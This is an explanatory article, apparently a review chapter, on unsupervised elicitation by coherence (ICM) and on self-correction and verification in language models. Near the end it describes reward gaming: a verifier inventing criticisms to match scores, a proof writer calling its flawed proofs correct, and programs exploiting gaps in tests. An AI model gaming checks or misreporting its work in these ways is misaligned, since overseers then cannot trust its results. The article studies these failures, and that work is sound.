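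Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with the company's own human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model gave the scores, so the comparison depends on how well that model judged the answers.

They then designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Coherence selects a concept that the model already represents strongly, with no guarantee that it is the one developers meant.

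### Two labellings that fit equally well

A small example, adapted from one by Wen and colleagues, shows how this selection works. A model has to label two claims as true or false: "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests". Three imaginary models give these probabilities to the possible labellings:

| Labelling | Model A | Model B | Model C |
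|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Both false | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Only the honesty claim true | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the code claim true | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Given either claim's label, model A predicts the same label for the other claim with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. "Both true" and "both false" therefore each get a P of 2 ln 0.9 = −0.21, while the mixed labellings get −4.6. Neither "both true" nor "both false" contains a contradiction, so ICM can rule out the mixed labellings but can't choose between "both true" and its reverse.

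Model B has learned from human writing that people call honesty harmless more often than they call lying harmless. When one claim is true, the model predicts with probability 0.94 that the other is true, but when one is false, it predicts with probability only 0.75 that the other is false. The score is now −0.13 for "both true" and −0.58 for "both false", so "both true" wins. The ordinary meaning of "harmless" broke the tie. If developers replaced the word with an invented one, model B would score the two labellings equally.

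Model C gives "both true" an even higher probability, but the scores are tied again because each label completely determines the other, so P is 0 either way. ICM measures how well each label follows from the rest, not how plausible the whole set is. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related score, for which the model predicts each label only from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives those labels produces its probability for the whole set, which is 0.90 for "both true" and 0.10 for "both false".

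Real models seem to behave more like B than C. When Wen and colleagues began the search for misconceptions with every label wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, so the model's existing understanding was usually strong enough to overcome the wrong labels.

As with sharpening, any improvement must come from what the model has already learned. Qiu and colleagues prove that their accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the right answers.

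Even with perfect probabilities, the most coherent answers are not always the most accurate. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% never use it. Half of that group put mustard on burgers, half put ketchup on chips, and the two habits are unrelated. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 30%, while mustard with ketchup has a probability of 17.5%. But a guess of mustard and ketchup would be right about each food 35% of the time, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. The coherent guess is more likely to be entirely right, but it gets fewer answers right on average.

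### How much coherence contributes

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries had answered opinion surveys. A model given ICM's labels as examples was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when given the real survey answers. They then randomly changed ICM's labels to make the set less coherent while keeping the same share correct, and accuracy dropped by about eight points. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect.

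Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. Errors that fit together leave a pattern easier to learn than random errors do. But the result probably depends on the labels following roughly the right pattern, because coherence would also have made a wrong pattern easier to learn.

Much of ICM's success may also have simpler causes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that simpler methods came close to ICM on the same tasks. For the chatbot replies, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it true labels, so the example apparently helped more by showing the form of the task than by giving the answer. The labels did matter on the mathematics task, where random ones gave about 61% and true ones 68%.

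The same researchers could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but people who need ICM don't have them.

They also found that the true labels may have leaked into the test on misconceptions. The rule against contradictions required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever their true labels were the same. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and all the answers listed are wrong. The rule therefore permits only "all true" or "all false", so a model that recognises one wrong answer can label the rest false without judging them.

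### When something stands out more than the truth

All these tasks favoured coherence, because the intended concept was also prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tasks where the intended concept was not prominent. They tested CCS and several other methods. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. It repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels.

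In one task, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how much the distraction stands out to the model.

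Another task used politicians' statements that fact-checkers had rated. Even with a prompt to identify the factually correct ones, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. The methods also failed to separate questions that have a correct answer from questions that don't. They assigned about as much confidence to their labels for political opinions as to their labels for mathematics.

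Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Developers would most want these methods for questions that people can't answer, where there are no true labels to show that the model has sorted the statements by something else.

### A few labels from outside

True labels for easier questions sometimes help. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correctly labeled, simple comparisons of numbers, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a large model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No unsupervised method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With a smaller model, the same kind of probe did so just 67% of the time. None of the combinations they tried was reliable across all the tasks.

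Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM also needs a capable model. On three of their four sets of questions, its labels made a small model, OLMo-3-7B, less accurate than it was with no examples. Even the large model did poorly on some countries, probably because it was trained on little text from them. For Nigeria, the researchers looked up the real survey answers to four questions where ICM's labels were least certain, then ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, while the labels became less coherent. When the four questions were chosen at random, accuracy reached only 42%.

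## Checking one's own reasoning when checking is easier than solving

A worked solution gives a model more to check than a bare answer, because the model can go back over each step. In 2023, however, researchers found that asking a model to recheck its steps often made its answers worse.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, told each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again in the light of the review. They allowed up to two reviews. The table gives the percentage of questions that two OpenAI models answered correctly:

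| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopping at the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the results in the right-hand column, the researchers compared each answer with the true one and stopped the process as soon as the two matched. Earlier papers got positive results because they used this rule, which lets a model correct its wrong answers and prevents it from changing the right ones.

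Even blind guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. Each common-sense question has five options. A model that got 75.8% right at first and then guessed among the options it had not yet tried would reach 81.9% after one retry and 87.9% after two, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

Without access to the true answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the school problems. Its changes turned right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. It did much worse on the common-sense questions, perhaps because the wrong options are often loosely relevant and a request to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. With a milder request, a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, lost only half a percentage point on each test, or one question out of 200.

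Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier comparisons. First, a model that reviews its work gets extra attempts, so it should be compared with a model that gets the same number of attempts without review. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers solved 83.0% of the school problems using nine responses, while a majority vote of nine separate answers solved 88.2%. Second, in a writing task, the request for a review had described the requirements more fully than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8% and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

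### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, got the first clearly positive result by training a model to revise its answers. Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. Kumar and colleagues then trained it with a reward that included a bonus for improving between attempts, and its second attempts became 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. During training, a program compared the model's answers with the correct ones, but the model had no such help in the test.

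Training on examples of corrections worked less well. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model on wrong answers paired with right ones, the second attempt gained only 1.8 points, mostly because the model learned to leave its answers unchanged. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers planted errors in solutions and trained models to correct them. The models did not learn to correct their own errors, even on toy problems.

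Newer *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, often go back over their work without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight such models and located every point where a possible answer appeared. After the first possible answer, more than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

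Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. The models trained on solutions with six were about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

These figures leave out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches its first answer. *FoE* (2026) suggests that more of the useful correction happens at this stage than later. It classes 67.1% of the corrections in a reasoning model's first solution as genuine, but most of those in later solutions as either fake or refusals to correct the error.

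Training can improve these models further. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model criticise its own solutions, then trained it only on the criticisms that agreed with the true answers, which served as an external standard. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55.6% to 60.2%. Training on the same number of its own correct solutions gave 57.9%. The criticisms may have helped, but the 2.3-point difference is less than one problem on this 30-problem test. Further training with rewards from an outside judge, GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.1%.

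Wang and colleagues also report that the model's reflections became more effective, which they measure by the share of reflections that occur in correct solutions. That share would rise with accuracy even if the reflections did nothing, so the accuracy scores are better evidence.

### When a second look helps

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers, without training either group to revise. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, reconsidering raised people's accuracy from 83.0% to 88.0%, while none of the five models changed by more than 1.4 points. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, people reduced their squared error by 18% by reconsidering, while the models increased theirs by 5% to 29%.

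Tao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. But the people improved without outside information. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to work out its answer, so further calculation can reveal the answer without new facts.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this on logic puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. The model has to make a formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, but to check one, the model only has to read through the formula. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice reasoning questions, again in percentages answered correctly:

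| Model | Puzzles, first | Puzzles, revised | Questions, first | Questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

When revising, the models rarely changed a correct puzzle solution to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of its puzzle answers and made no correct ones wrong, but on the reasoning questions it corrected 12.75% and made 13.25% wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The extra computation is unlikely to explain why so few correct answers became wrong.

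### Measuring the gap

The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a system is at checking answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure it as the gain in a model's accuracy when it keeps only the answers that pass its own check. They sample 128 answers to each question and have the model judge each one once. They then use the true answers to compare the accuracy of the answers the model kept with the accuracy of all 128.

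Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. Its check approves 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60% are right, so the gap is 20 points. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the check approves a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the kept answers is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Approved answers are more accurate than the model's answers overall only if the check approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. If 40% of the answers are correct and the check approves three-quarters of both the correct and the wrong ones, 40% of the approved answers will be correct. The share of correct verdicts would be a poor measure of the check, because a model that is wrong 91% of the time could get 91% of its verdicts right by rejecting everything.

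On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point between the accuracy of the answers a model approved and that of all its answers, in models of every size they tested. A model that does not know who wrote a book has little to check a name against. On small Sudoku puzzles, they found a large gap, but only for the largest models. One with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and 25.8% of the solutions it approved were right. Checking a four-by-four grid only means looking for repeated numbers, but a version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing from it, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

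When a model trained on the answers it had approved, the gap closed within two or three rounds. Its single answers to school mathematics problems improved, but it became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest its checks were rejecting unusual correct answers.

### Reaching 18 with four numbers

In the Countdown puzzle, a player has to combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6, 7 and 25, and the target is 18. It is tempting to write 25 − 7, but this leaves out the 4 and the 6. One solution is

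(25 − 4) × 6 ÷ 7 = 18.

A player can order the four numbers in 24 ways, choose the three operations in 64 ways and place the brackets in five ways, which gives 7,680 possible expressions, many of them equivalent. To check one, the player only has to calculate its value once and see whether it uses all the numbers.

He and colleagues, whose work on majority votes showed how such rewards can collapse, trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then read a list of rules and judged whether the expression met them. They compared this with training on a program's verdicts and with training on the model's confidence in its own words. The scores in the self-verification run came from different places:

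| Score | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification reward | The model's verdict, true or false | Training |
| Ground-truth reward | A program that evaluated the expression | Measurement |
| Reward accuracy | How often the model's verdict matched the program's | Measurement |

The program apparently did not set the training reward in this run, although one sentence in the paper could suggest that it did. If it had, the reward would always have matched the program's score, and the reward's accuracy could not have fallen.

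Reward accuracy did fall, at around step 200. He and his colleagues think the model was starting to write expressions that its own check wrongly approved. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the program's score kept rising. Self-verification also gave much better results on new puzzles than the confidence reward did.

The recovery in reward accuracy is weak evidence that the model became a better checker. If a model approves everything and 60% of its expressions are right, its reward accuracy is 0.6, and this rises as its solutions improve. The program's score is better evidence of improvement because it measures the solutions directly. A comparison with random rewards would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model's verdicts.

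The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller model learned when given detailed checking instructions, which told it not to look for a new solution, but it did not learn when given a shorter set. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues call self-verification an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But it is not an external standard, because the model still does the checking. If the model calculates 21 × 6 as 108 while solving a puzzle, it may make the same mistake while checking.

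### Teaching a model to grade proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is harder to check than a puzzle, because a correct conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write proofs and find the faults in them.

The training began with human judgement. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers used these scores to train a verifier. If it gave s′ to a proof that a mathematician had scored s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

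A verifier could earn this reward even if its criticisms were false. Suppose a proof omits a detail in step 3 and the mathematician gives it 0.5. A verifier that invents an error in step 5 and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. Mathematicians therefore also scored a set of the verifier's criticisms on whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on these judgements and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

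The average quality of the criticisms then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the mathematicians' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so some of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The proof writer needed training in self-assessment too. It tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues had it write a proof followed by its own assessment, and rewarded both:

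reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-score × quality of its assessment.

The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier scores the quality of the model's self-assessment. If the assessment is perfect in quality, a correct proof with a self-score of 1 earns the full reward of 1, while a worthless proof earns 0.24 with a self-score of 0 and nothing with a self-score of 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it.

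As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and people took longer to find them. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human graders entirely. The verifier analysed each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the procedure checked several times whether the fault was real and accepted the majority result. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof was labelled 1.

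Repeated analysis can find errors that a single reading would probably miss. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, extra analyses will not help, and the faulty proof will enter the training data with a perfect score. Shao and colleagues could look for such errors only by comparing the labels with expert judgements, and they report that the two agreed well.

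For the final tests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from China's 2024 Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

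The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and when the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. Its self-assessment was therefore good on these 24 problems. This is stronger evidence than Shao and colleagues' results on repeated revision, for which their own verifier supplied the scores. The model needed no grader to assess a new proof, but it had learned how from mathematicians' scores.

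### What programs and proof checkers leave unchecked

If a model writes its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, the checker rejects the proof if it has a gap, even one that the model would overlook in all 64 analyses. Seed-Prover, a system that writes its proofs this way, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Running a program is a similarly independent test, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose a model has to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests are 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, although it wrongly accepts 1900. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic rewards of this kind may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created.

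He and colleagues argue that such verifiers remain equally reliable as models improve. Lean will apply the same rules to a stronger model. But incomplete tests can become less useful during training, because the model is rewarded for any program that passes, including one that exploits a gap in the tests.

Proof checkers have a related weakness, since someone has to translate the problem into formal language first and the checker doesn't verify that translation. In ordinary arithmetic, no number satisfies n − 5 = n − 3. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 and 2 − 3 are both 0. If a model translates the problem using natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that a solution exists, even though the original problem has none.

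Mistranslating a problem into formal language does little harm when the proof is used only for training, because a valid proof of an unintended theorem is still a valid proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, trained on millions of automatically translated problems. A mistranslation matters when someone relies on the proof to settle the original question. That person can check the translation by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, or by trying it on cases with known answers.
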